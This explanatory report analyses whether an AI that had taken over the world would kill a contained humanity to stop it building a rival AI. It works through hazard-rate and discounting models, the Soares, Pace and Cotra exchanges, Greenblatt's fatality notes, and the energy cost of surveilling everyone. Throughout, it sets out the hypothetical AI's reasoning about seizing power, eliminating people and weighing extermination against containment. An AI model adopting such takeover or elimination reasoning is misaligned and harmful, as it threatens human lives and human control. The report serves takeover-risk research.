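# Would a long-lived AI eliminate a humanity it had already contained?

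## Why would a defeated and contained humanity still be a danger?

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems take control of the world away from people and keep it. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, describes it as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". Most writing on the subject is about whether this could happen and how to prevent it. A smaller dispute is about whether an AI that had already won would kill the surviving humans even if it could keep them alive and under watch using almost none of its resources. Some argue that it would, because people under watch would keep some small chance of building a second AI that could oppose the first, and over a long enough future, the chance that they eventually succeed becomes large.

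Here, the *ruling AI* is the AI, or coordinated group of AIs, that holds effectively all power after a takeover. It is presumably a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. *Contained humanity* means the people who survive without power, under lasting restriction and surveillance by the ruling AI. A *rival AI* is a new AI, built by contained humans, that could oppose or obstruct the ruling AI. *Elimination* means killing all humans, as distinct from restricting, disabling or storing them.

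The argument applies only to an *optimizer*, an AI that has a goal, compares the likely results of its possible actions, and takes the one that serves the goal best. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib described such systems as having goals of their own that they pursue "over time in a coherent and rational way". In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect these systems to be misaligned by default, meaning that they pursue goals humans do not want, and expect this to put them in strategic competition with humans. An optimizer that kills people does so because it estimates that killing them serves its goal, not because it hates them. The argument does not cover an AI that acts on a loose set of habits, or one whose goals extend no further than next week.

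The question also assumes a ruling AI that no longer needs human labour, since an AI that relied on people to run its power stations would not survive killing them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when that dependence might end. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems with enough mines, factories and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number without any physical or mental work from people. Cotra thinks AI systems would seem to need this before they could drive humanity extinct, and puts the odds of reaching it within ten years at better than even. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years.

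They agree that there could be a stage in between. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, whereas Cotra had suggested a thousand. The AI's need for their labour would protect those workers for as long as it lasted. When that need ended, the AI would already have a working surveillance system, which makes continuing to watch people seem easier than building a system from scratch.

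### Three reasons to kill

People who expect an AI takeover to end in extinction usually point to the AI's use of resources. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, repeats the argument of the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that humans "are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields perhaps ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The sun matters more, because an AI that surrounded it with collectors or took it apart would leave the Earth to freeze, whether or not it had any use for human bodies.

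In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) estimates that an AI would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its solar energy by leaving a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion fortune, and argues that Arnault would refuse.

An AI might also eliminate people to win the struggle for control. In Cotra's essay, an imaginary company trains a model called Alex by rewarding it for results that people rate highly. Cotra argues that once many copies of Alex are at work in the world and human oversight has weakened, its best strategy is to seize power and defend it against people who try to take it back, "including by eliminating them". People could still hurt Alex at that stage, for example by destroying the data centres it runs on. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment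 researcher, replied to Soares that conflict was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, above all a war among AIs in which a few days' head start could decide who gets what.

From here on, the only motive at issue is security after victory. Contained humans have nothing left that could hurt the ruling AI, so the only danger is that they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Humans are the only species known to have built a superintelligence, and such a rival is about the only thing on Earth that could threaten the first.

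The security motive for eliminating humanity has no built-in limit, unlike the motives of saving resources and winning a war. Humans can use up only so many resources, roughly the Earth's share of sunlight, and the motive to win a war ends when the war is won. But a rival AI built by humans could in principle threaten everything the ruling AI owns, and that possibility lasts as long as humans do. The ruling AI could therefore have a security reason to kill humans even if the sunlight they use is not worth killing them for. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs with even a slight regard for humanity might let it live on without power, much as humans would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were "trivially cheap and completely safe to ensure". According to the security argument, sparing humanity would take few resources but would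 not be completely safe.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument has five premises. Beneath each is the question that tests it.

1. **Humans built one superintelligence and could build another.** The knowledge that made the first one possible would have to survive among contained humans, or they would have to work it out again.
   *Could contained humans keep or rediscover the knowledge to build AI?*

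2. **No watch is perfect.** Whatever guards and locks the ruling AI installs, there remains a *residual risk*, the chance that a damaging rival appears in spite of every precaution.
   *What would it take to watch every human indefinitely?*

3. **The future is very long.** A chance too slight to worry about in any one century comes round again in the next, and there may be a great many centuries.
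   *How does a small yearly chance add up over a very long time?*

4. **The ruling AI gives later times nearly full weight.** Its *horizon*, meaning how far into the future its aims reach, is distant, and its *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which it gives less weight to later outcomes, is close to zero. An AI that cares little about the year one million has little reason to act now against a rival that might turn up then.
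   *How does a small yearly chance add up?* covers what discounting does to the total. *Should an agent act on chances this small?* covers whether the total should move anyone.

5. **Killing ends the risk cheaply.** It costs little, it works, and nothing gentler works as well for the price.
   *Could the danger be removed without killing everyone?* and *How small must the remaining risk be for sparing humans to pay?*

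The argument concludes from these premises that the ruling AI would eliminate humanity even if feeding and housing it took no resources. That doesn't quite follow, because the argument also needs a rival to be able to do enough harm to be worth preventing. This is easy to take for granted because the word "superintelligence" suggests great harm, but a rival built in secret by people with almost no hardware might not be very capable. The whole argument therefore depends on the question *How much damage could a rival built in containment do?*

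The premises also depend on each other, so if one fails, the others may no longer matter. If the knowledge to build AI is permanently lost, the length of the future doesn't matter. If the ruling AI discounts the future at even a modest rate, lapses in its surveillance of humanity matter to it only if they happen within the next few centuries.

### Soares's version

Soares argues that humanity could still be a danger because, having just produced one superintelligence, it could produce another if nobody stopped it. Humans by themselves might stand no chance against the AI, but "the next superintelligence humanity builds could in principle be a problem". Since the post has already given reasons involving energy why the AI wouldn't leave people alone, Soares calls that outcome "overdetermined". The AI could instead build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever humans came up with next,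 but Soares thinks taking the humans apart is probably easier.

In a footnote, Soares extends the comparison to surveillance. Pervasive monitoring would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a competing superintelligence, while the people under it did their best to subvert it. Soares writes that killing them "sounds much easier", and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He says in the main text that a capable AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, but a second footnote adds, "Or actually before that, so that we don't create other AIs." If so, the AI could have a security motive to kill humans while they were still of some use, and their labour would protect them less than the debate over self-sufficient AI suggests.

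The post briefly compares two jobs and argues that one looks easier. Ease is a good guide to what a new and hard-pressed ruler will do, but a weaker guide for an AI with a solar system at its disposal. Both jobs might take so little of the AI's effort that the difference wouldn't affect its choice, and Christiano made roughly this point in his reply to the post. The post gives no figures for the resources monitoring would take or the harm a rival might do.

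Soares never claimed that the post was more than a collection of familiar points, and it concerns only an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. When questioned in the comments, Soares agreed that the post's author had not thought about the matter much. Soares also thought it unlikely that humanity would live on confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level", but set that disagreement aside as off topic. That scenario is close to what this report means by a contained humanity.

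The post's argument doesn't depend on a long future. Soares's AI would kill people in the first week because watching them would already be a nuisance. The argument that small chances add up over an enormous span comes from an earlier conversation.

### The exchange of 2022

That conversation took place in the comments on Cotra's essay on LessWrong. A reader had asked why a superintelligence would bother to take over, any more than God would take over from the ants. Cotra replied by distinguishing, more sharply than the essay had, between taking over and killing everyone afterwards. "Takeover" meant the steps an AI would take to stop people regaining control while it was still vulnerable. Those steps would probably involve violence, perhaps on the scale of past conquests by technologically stronger peoples. But Cotra had no confidence that an AI with godlike powers would go on to kill everyone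 for their atoms. It might well leave the Earth alone, since that would take so few of its resources.

Ben Pace, one of the people who run the site, answered with the security argument that the humans might build another AI, which could break out and threaten the existence of the first. At that point, Pace guessed only that the first AI would want to neutralise humanity's computing capabilities "in a bunch of ways". Cotra pointed out that this does not require extinction, since making sure that humans and their future AIs posed no threat should be about as easy for a very powerful AI as vaporising the planet.

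Pace was not so sure. Pace's first ideas were a world government that forbids computers, or a special AI that oversees the Earth and makes sure nobody builds one. Both looked complicated, especially if people were to stay free to live in ways they value and run their own small societies. Eradicating everyone looked easy by comparison, and Pace thought an AI could "surely" do it in less than a day.

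Cotra then dropped the assumption that the ruling AI would need to prevent anything. The AI would have far more computing power than people could ever gather on Earth, so it could let them build what they liked, without watching closely, and defeat the result. This argument challenges the unstated step about harm, and if it succeeds, how well the AI watches people hardly matters.

Pace replied that an army of a billion soldiers can treat an army of a hundred as barely a nuisance, but did not feel able to say the same of an AI facing a smaller AI with a trillionth of its computing power. No one has much experience with contests between minds of very different strength. In a note added nine days later, Pace conceded that such a rival was unlikely to threaten the ruling AI's existence, but argued that the case for eliminating humanity still holds as long as the AI would lose notably more from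 the threat than from killing all the humans. Pace found the loss from the threat confusing to estimate, and thought it might be many orders of magnitude larger.

This is logically right, and it means that even a very small threat could be reason enough to eliminate humanity. A rival that loses every battle but wrecks a few installations first has still harmed the ruling AI, and eliminating that rival would take less than a day's work. But when the harm and effort being compared are this small, any slight value the AI places on living humans is large enough to matter, and Pace's comparison leaves that value out.

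According to another comment on Cotra's side of the dispute, the ruling AI could assign each person several small superintelligent drones, able to observe them continually and restrain any physical action. It could also build controls into every computer and robot. People could then live in great comfort, while the drones would stop them from building anything that might damage the AI's civilisation or setting off "vacuum collapse", a hypothetical physical catastrophe in which empty space falls into a lower energy state and destroys whatever the change reaches. This would take a tiny portion of the solar system's resources, according to the comment.

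Pace doubted that the commenter's proposal would hold for 10³⁶ years, which seemed long enough for "some Ramanujan-like figure" to work out the basics of an AI in their head and pass them on. Srinivasa Ramanujan was a largely self-taught Indian mathematician who reached deep results in the early twentieth century with little access to other people's work. The figure's followers might then find a hiding place that the drones had missed, or a physical medium for computation that the drones did not recognise as one. Pace added that in so much time people might also produce "super-babies", people with greatly enhanced intelligence, or find other shortcuts that nobody has yet thought of.

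The Ramanujan example is powerful because the danger starts as an idea in someone's head. Drones that restrain every physical action can stop a person from assembling a machine, but they can't detect an idea by watching the person's hands. Someone still has to tell someone else, though, and at some point the idea has to run on something physical, in a world full of guards far cleverer than the people they are guarding. Pace's scenario therefore requires the guards to fail at stopping physical actions, the task they specialise in, at least once in a very large number of tries.

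Pace also considered the possibility that the arrangement would last only as long as the sun, about 5 × 10⁹ years, and said that the loss of value would be essentially the same as in extinction. But that loss is humanity's, and an AI deciding whether to kill its captives would have no reason to consider it. A shorter span would also give the captives fewer chances to escape, but the exchange includes almost nothing about those chances. Pace gave no yearly probability of escape, and described 10³⁶ as a "cached number", remembered from once having asked how long life could last in this universe.

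## How does a small yearly chance add up over a very long time?

We need a *hazard rate*, h, to judge the risk over Pace's 10³⁶ years. This is the chance per year that a rival AI appears, given that none has appeared so far. A ruling AI deciding what to do with humanity would want to know the *cumulative risk*, which is the chance that at least one rival appears over T years.

### A constant yearly chance

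The easiest way to get from h to the cumulative risk is through the chance that nothing happens. A single year passes without a rival with probability 1 − h. If h is the same every year, two years in a row pass quietly with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The cumulative risk is the remainder:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T ≈ 1 − e^(−hT)

The approximation on the right, where e is 2.718…, is almost exact when h is small. It depends only on hT, the yearly chance times the number of years. When hT is far below 1, the cumulative risk is about hT, so doubling the time roughly doubles the risk. At hT = 1 the risk is 63%, and at hT = 5 it is above 99%.

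Over the Sun's remaining 5 billion years, a yearly hazard rate of one in a billion gives hT = 5, so a rival is nearly certain to appear. At one in a trillion, hT is 0.005 and the cumulative risk is about 0.5%.

| Hazard rate per year | Cumulative risk over 5 × 10⁹ years | Cumulative risk over 10³⁶ years |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.3% | practically certain |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5% | practically certain |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | practically certain |
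| 10⁻⁴⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

The last two rows come from working backwards from a total risk to a yearly hazard rate. Suppose the ruling AI wants the total risk to stay below one in a billion (*How small must the remaining risk be for sparing humans to pay?* discusses what total it would accept). It needs a yearly hazard rate below 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ if containment lasts as long as the Sun, and below 10⁻⁴⁵ if it lasts for Pace's 10³⁶ years.

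No record of past success could show that a containment system was that good. If the ruling AI watched humanity for 5 billion years without one escape, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the hazard rate had been below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year (by the usual statistical rule, three divided by the number of years without an escape). To believe the rate was as low as 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, it would have to rely on its understanding of why escape is so hard.

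Mathematically, the security argument is strongest when the future has no end. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks what it would take for anything, from a hard drive's contents to a civilisation, to last for ever. If the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 1, the chance of lasting for ever is zero. The same proof applies to the ruling AI's freedom from rivals, so an AI that keeps humans for ever at any fixed yearly risk above zero will eventually face a rival.

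But T counts only the years in which contained humans exist. If the ruling AI leaves them on Earth and lets them die out with the Sun, hT cannot exceed 5 × 10⁹ × h, even if the AI itself lasts for 10³⁶ years. At one in a trillion per year, the risk is at most 0.5%. The AI could also reconsider later, so sparing people today doesn't commit it to the total risk. At one in a billion per year, a thousand years of containment before reconsidering carries a risk of one in a million.

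Economists have used the same formula for human extinction. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% per year. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a rate that never changed would give humanity about nine chances in ten of getting through the next hundred years. The probability of extinction would reach 99.3% after 5,000 years, and humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. (The 99.3% matches the table because 0.001 × 5,000 is also 5.) The post describes the first figure as plausible, if depressing, and the other two as much too pessimistic. It attributes the pessimism to the assumption that there is a single fixed rate, known with certainty. The security argument usually makes the same assumption without stating it.

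### Hazards that fall

If the hazard rate changes from year to year, the cumulative risk depends on the sum of the yearly rates, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ and so on, instead of hT. An endless series of positive numbers can have a finite sum. For example, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. So a yearly risk that never reaches zero can still have a small total over an infinite future if it falls fast enough.

Eubanks gives an example in which each year's hazard is 60% of the year before's. The total risk over an infinite future then equals two and a half years of risk at the starting rate. A slower decline can also keep the total finite. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider a risk proportional to 1/t^α, where t is the time elapsed. The total is finite whenever α is greater than 1.

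At α = 1, the total has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that the ruling AI might not care. A hazard of 10⁻⁹ in the first year, half that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on adds up to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ by the time the Sun dies, and to 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ after 10³⁶ years. If the rate had stayed at 10⁻⁹, a rival would almost certainly have appeared within the first 5 billion years.

Adding more guards could make the hazard fall. Suppose a person or a file has N backup copies, each with a chance μ of being lost in a given period. If the losses are independent, all the copies are lost together with probability μ^N. Sandberg and Armstrong, who studied this case, show that the number of copies need grow only with the logarithm of time to leave some chance of surviving for ever. The same arithmetic applies to layers of guards that must all fail at once. If each layer fails in 1% of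 years, ten independent layers have a joint failure rate of 10⁻²⁰ a year, which is low enough for the Sun's lifetime in the table above. Twenty-three layers reach 10⁻⁴⁶, low enough for 10³⁶ years, so slightly more than doubling the number of layers lengthens the span by a factor of about 10²⁶.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that "common-mode risks", which strike every copy in the same way, would in practice soon outweigh the chance of many separate accidents at once. Eubanks uses the example of a giant comet to show that any constant yearly chance of losing everything together brings the odds of lasting for ever back to zero, however many copies there are. One mind, or one closely coordinated group, would presumably design all the ruling AI's guards, and people who found a blind spot in one layer might find it in all of them.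 Past a certain number of layers, h is the chance of a shared flaw, and adding another layer of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

The ruling AI could also get better at containing humans. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast people should develop AI. In its main scenario, the knowledge gained from each month of safety research reduces every later hazard by 8.3%. If a ruling AI could improve its containment at that pace indefinitely, its total future risk would equal about twelve months of risk at the starting rate. But the 8.3% is based on judgments about human researchers this decade, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for a ruling AI, which could also run out of things to learn.

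The same model distinguishes *state hazard*, which grows with the time spent in a given condition, from *step hazard*, which comes with each advance regardless of how long it takes. For example, if escapes are likely mostly when the ruling AI replaces one generation of guards with another, the risk depends on the number of replacements rather than the years between them. In that case, an AI that kept one good system would add very little risk over a billion years.

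Researchers disagree about whether humanity's own risks will fall in this way. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the danger of extinction is high for a few centuries and then drops permanently to a low level. A model by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that a rich enough society would spend so much on safety that its risk would fall towards zero. Thorstad replies that real societies underspend on safety, partly because each country would rather leave the cost to others and partly because election cycles are short. A ruling AI with no other states to bargain with and no voters would face neither problem. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage such risks. A ruling AI is such an entity, so there is more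 reason to expect its risk to fall than to expect humanity's to fall now.

If the yearly hazard falls sharply once nobody alive remembers how to build AI, most of the risk comes early. Suppose the hazard is one in ten thousand per year for the first century, while people who remember are still alive, and 10⁻¹⁵ per year afterwards. The first century then contributes about 1%, and the next 5 billion years add five in a million. The length of the future is therefore nearly irrelevant to the total risk. If the AI has a security reason to kill people, that reason applies immediately and is mostly gone a hundred years later.

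Hazards can also rise. Pace's "super-babies" would make contained humanity more dangerous with time, and so would gradually accumulating knowledge of how the guards work. A hazard that began at 10⁻¹⁵ a year and doubled every hundred million years would make a rival more likely than not well before the Sun died. If the hazard stayed constant, the total chance over the Sun's remaining life would be only about five in a million. How the hazard changes over time therefore matters at least as much as where it starts, and that change depends on whether the guards or the captives improve faster.

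### When the ruling AI does not know the rate

So far we have assumed that the ruling AI knows the hazard rate. In practice it would have a range of guesses, and averaging the results across those guesses gives a different answer from using the average guess.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the standard case, which comes from a 1998 paper by Sozou. Suppose the true hazard rate is constant but unknown, and that the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k: low rates are the most probable, and higher ones become steadily less so. For any particular rate λ, the chance of getting through T years is e^(−λT). Averaged over all the rates the agent thinks possible, this becomes

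survival = 1 / (1 + kT)

With a mean rate of 10⁻⁹ per year over 5 billion years, kT is 5 and the chance of no rival is 1/6, or about 17%. If the AI knew the rate was exactly 10⁻⁹, it would put the chance at 0.7%. The first figure is higher because the rate may be well below the mean. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, for example, containment has a 61% chance of lasting until the Sun dies, and low rates like this contribute most of the 1/6.

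*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a more general version, (1 + kT/n)^(−n), where a larger n means the agent is more confident about the rate. Sozou's formula is the case n = 1. As n grows without limit, the doubt disappears and the formula returns to e^(−kT).

The extinction debate has a simpler example, with only two guesses. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's 0.1% too high by at least a factor of ten. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the true rate, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is the average of its chances under each rate, which is 18%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that Ng is right. Averaging the rates themselves, to 0.055%, would wrongly put the chance at 0.4%. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general result of this type about discount rates, which *Hyperbolic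 Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) restates: someone unsure which constant rate to use should discount the very distant future at the lowest of the possible rates.

Years are not independent trials for someone who does not know the rate, because each quiet year is slight evidence that the rate is low and should lower the estimate for the next year. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the expected hazard as the average of the agent's updated beliefs. If those beliefs start as an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected hazard after T quiet years is k/(1 + kT). After 5 billion quiet years, the ruling AI's estimate would have fallen from 10⁻⁹ a year to a sixth of that, even if the guards had not improved.

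Some of the doubt may be about a fixed fact rather than a yearly chance. The economist Talbot Page, whom the forum post quotes, observed that for some suspected catastrophes "there is only one 'trial'", because the catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false. Pace's worry that people might find a physical medium for computation that the drones do not recognise is partly like this. If no such medium exists within human reach, nobody will find one in 10³⁶ years of trying, and multiplying a yearly chance by the number of years greatly overstates the danger. If one is within reach, people may well find it early.

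However, mixing cases with different risks can make constant hazards appear to fall. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. He withdrew the idea in 2026 because the failure rate seemed to decline as tasks went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the decline might come from combining tasks with different constant rates. A ruling AI that kept humans in many separate settlements could likewise mistake this effect for improving security. The badly guarded settlements would have escapes first, so the record of the remaining ones would improve even though none had become safer.

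Uncertainty about the yearly chance probably does little to protect contained humanity. If the mean yearly chance is 10⁻⁹, uncertainty lowers the cumulative risk over the Sun's lifetime from 99.3% to 83%, which is unlikely to change the ruling AI's mind. When the cumulative risk is already small, uncertainty makes practically no difference. With a mean of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, for example, the risk is one in a billion whether or not the AI is sure of the rate.

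Uncertainty can also make the total risk much higher by raising the mean yearly hazard. The ruling AI might be almost sure that its guards hold the yearly hazard to 10⁻¹⁹, but allow a one-in-a-million chance that it has misunderstood something and the true figure is 10⁻⁹. That possibility alone adds a risk of about one in a million over the Sun's lifetime, a thousand times the limit of one in a billion. For totals this low, the AI's confidence in its own analysis matters more than the strength of the guards, and it is hard to say how any mind could justify that much confidence.

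### What discounting does to the total

An escape in four billion years counts as much toward the cumulative risk as one next week, but an agent that gives less weight to later outcomes would consider it less bad. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord writes the expected value of the future as a sum over time of the product of three things: the value produced at each moment, the weight the agent gives that moment, and the probability that the agent, or civilisation, has survived until then.

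Take the simplest case. The ruling AI gets the same value v every year, discounts at a rate r, and loses everything if a rival appears. Without rivals, the discounted total is v/r. With a hazard rate h, the value at time t counts only if no rival has come, so its weight falls from e^(−rt) to e^(−(r + h)t), and the total falls to v/(r + h). The share of its expected value that the AI loses by living with the hazard is therefore

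share lost = h / (h + r)

With h at one in a billion and a discount rate r of 1%, the share lost is one part in ten million. Discounting at 1% gives the whole future about as much weight as a hundred years would have at full value, and a yearly chance of one in a billion adds up to one in ten million over a hundred years. With r at 10⁻¹², the AI in effect looks ahead a trillion years, and the share lost is 99.9%. When h and r are equal, the share lost is half.

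Economists often discount the future at 1% a year. Ord points out that at this rate, damage that begins in 500 years and continues for a billion years is less bad than a single year of the same damage today. An AI that discounted the future this steeply would have no security reason to worry about Pace's Ramanujan figure, who might be born more than 500 years from now. Premise 4 of the security argument, that the ruling AI gives later times nearly full weight, therefore requires either a discount rate not much above the hazard rate or an AI that is bothered by very small losses.

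If containment ends with the Sun, the formula needs one more factor. For an exposure of L years, the share lost is h/(h + r) × (1 − e^(−(h + r)L)). If h and r are both one in a trillion a year, the AI loses half if humans are around forever, but only about 0.5% if containment ends with the Sun. The end date therefore matters a great deal to a very patient AI, but makes practically no difference to one that discounts at 1% a year.

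The formula also assumes a constant flow of value, whereas an AI spreading through space would own more each century. Sandberg and Armstrong note that physical growth can be at most cubic, because everything an expanding civilisation can reach lies within a sphere whose radius grows no faster than light. If value grows as the cube of time, later years count for more and the share lost is about four times as large, as long as h is much smaller than r. At a discount rate of 1% that still leaves it below one part in a million. (Growth may also put most of the AI's property out of a rival's reach, which *How much damage could a rival built in containment do?* considers.)

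All this assumes a fixed discount rate. Uncertainty about hazards can produce a rate that declines with time, and Fedus and colleagues note that people and animals often seem to discount this way, giving a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Suppose a ruling AI used those weights with k at 1% per year, which would make it as impatient as the economist in the first year, and counted nothing beyond the Sun's lifetime. A yearly hazard of one in a billion would reduce its expected value by about 12%, more than a million times the loss at a fixed 1%. An AI could therefore look short-sighted in all its everyday choices and still have reason to care about an escape in the remote future.

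Nobody knows which of these attitudes a ruling AI would have. Developers who train AI by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards, normally set a discount factor for each step, but Tannira and Bettencourt describe it as mostly a computational convenience. The factor applies to steps within a training task, and a system trained with it could end up caring almost any amount about the year one million.

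### Dangers that have nothing to do with humans

The ruling AI could lose everything in other ways. It might meet a stronger civilisation, its goals might drift as it rebuilds itself, or the group of AIs might fall out. Call the combined yearly rate of all such disasters b. A disaster of this kind in year t makes everything after t worthless, exactly as if the AI had stopped caring, so b simply joins the discount rate:

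share lost = h / (h + r + b)

Tannira and Bettencourt find the same addition in fields from evolutionary biology to economics. For example, an animal that may die before next season behaves as though it valued next season's offspring less than this season's.

Suppose the ruling AI has no time preference (r = 0) and keeps the risk from humans at one in a billion per year for as long as it lasts. If humans are the only danger, it will eventually lose everything to a rival. But if it also faces a one-in-a-million chance each year of an unrelated disaster, sparing humans lowers its expected value by only 0.1%, because the disaster will probably come first.

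Thorstad uses this effect to argue against people who believe both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger is astronomically valuable. In the simplest version of the argument, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, the expected value of the whole future is equal to the value of four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. Removing a single danger therefore achieves little if the others will soon cause extinction anyway.

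Most measures against extinction lower the risk for a few centuries at best, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that would remove it for all time. But an AI that killed all humans would permanently remove one source of risk to itself. Under Thorstad's formula, permanently removing a fraction f of the total risk raises the value of the future by f/(1 − f) times its original value. Eliminating humans would therefore add 0.1% if they account for a thousandth of the AI's risk, and would make the future ten times as valuable if they account for nine-tenths.

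So the security motive is strongest in an AI that is otherwise safe. A ruling AI with long-term aims would work hard to remove its other dangers, and each success would make humans a larger share of the danger that remained. But the same skills should help it keep humans contained. If it can reduce the yearly chance of its own goals drifting to 10⁻¹⁵, it can probably also keep the yearly chance that people with no computers build one below 10⁻⁹. The ratio of h to b could therefore rise or fall, and so far nobody has offered a good reason to expect humans to be the last danger left.

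### Patience and the cost of delay

A patient AI cares more than an impatient one about the chance that humans will escape in the distant future. But an impatient AI is not necessarily better for humans, because sparing them also takes time, and an impatient AI minds that delay more.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt says the main drawback for an AI of keeping people alive is having to build its industry a little more slowly or carefully around them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control, which would matter little to a patient AI. Greenblatt makes an exception for "impatient" AIs, which would lose more than one part in a million from a month's delay. Such an AI might let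 everyone die even if it cared about them slightly.

That threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0012% per year. An AI with that rate would still be very patient by human standards, since an economist who discounts at 1% per year uses a rate about eight hundred times higher. At 1%, the AI would lose about one part in 1,200 of everything it values by waiting a month.

The table compares this with the loss from rivals, assuming a yearly hazard of one in a billion with no end date. The delay column leaves out the small loss of resources that even a perfectly patient AI would suffer.

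| Discount rate per year | Share lost to rivals | Share lost to a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.9% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

An AI in the top row has practically no security reason to kill people, but a comparatively strong reason not to wait for them. The reverse is true in the bottom row. The AI loses least by sparing humans at a discount rate between these extremes, around 0.01%, where the losses from the security risk and from waiting are about equal and come to about two parts in 100,000. If the hazard rate is lower, the AI loses least at a lower discount rate, and the combined loss is smaller. Making the hazard rate 1,000 times lower reduces that loss only about thirtyfold.

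Ord shows that the discount rate doesn't affect some choices about the long-term future, such as whether to accept an immediate risk of extinction for a permanent improvement in the quality of life. Ord notes with regret that it does affect how to weigh years of delay against a risk of extinction. It also affects the ruling AI's choice, because the AI bears the loss from delay at the start but faces the risk from rivals for as long as humans remain.

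There is some reason to expect a ruling AI to be relatively patient. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An AI that discounts the future heavily has less to gain from ruling the world, especially if much of the value is discounted away by the time it wins, and it is more likely to accept a deal that people offer it now. The AIs that do take over would therefore tend to be patient, though an impatient one might still seize power if it could do so quickly. This tendency makes premise 4 more plausible for an AI that has already won than for AI systems in general. It also means that the danger from humans would depend mainly on how low the ruling AI could make the hazard rate.

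## What would it take to watch every human indefinitely?

How far the ruling AI could lower the hazard rate depends on how well it could watch people and on the *monitoring burden*, meaning the resources that watching would use and the delays and errors it would cause. The AI would need guards and sensors for every person, and controls on any computer or robot within people's reach. It would also have to keep people alive, investigate alarms, most of them false, and check that the guards were still doing their job.

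Energy is a convenient measure of most of what this surveillance would require, because an AI with a solar system's resources could presumably build whatever it had the energy to run. Energy doesn't measure delay, but the AI could probably set up the surveillance during the month or less that Greenblatt allows for building its industry around people.

### The energy budget

A human body runs on about 100 watts, the figure that *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* uses. Eight billion people therefore use about 8 × 10¹¹ watts. Ten guards per person, each using as much power as a person, would need 8 × 10¹² watts, which is less than half the power that human civilisation uses today. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an AI that collected all of it would use about one part in fifty trillion of its energy on guards.

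A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* reached much the same conclusion without working it out. The commenter argues that several superintelligent AI police per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, "let alone a trillionth of the resources". The first comparison is wrong at ten guards per person, since the guards would use ten times as much energy as the people. The second is right, because a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 48 kilowatts per person, enough for 480 guards each. The commenter adds that the police could also look after people and run the local machinery, so only part of their energy would go to security.

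The least certain number here is the 100 watts per guard. A human brain uses about 20, so an intelligent guard that runs on 100 is physically possible, but today's hardware is nowhere near that efficient. A site with 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) draws about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt per chip, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The table shows how the budget changes if each guard uses more power, still with ten guards per person.

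| Power per guard | Roughly equivalent to | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts | one human body | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 kilowatt | one H100 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
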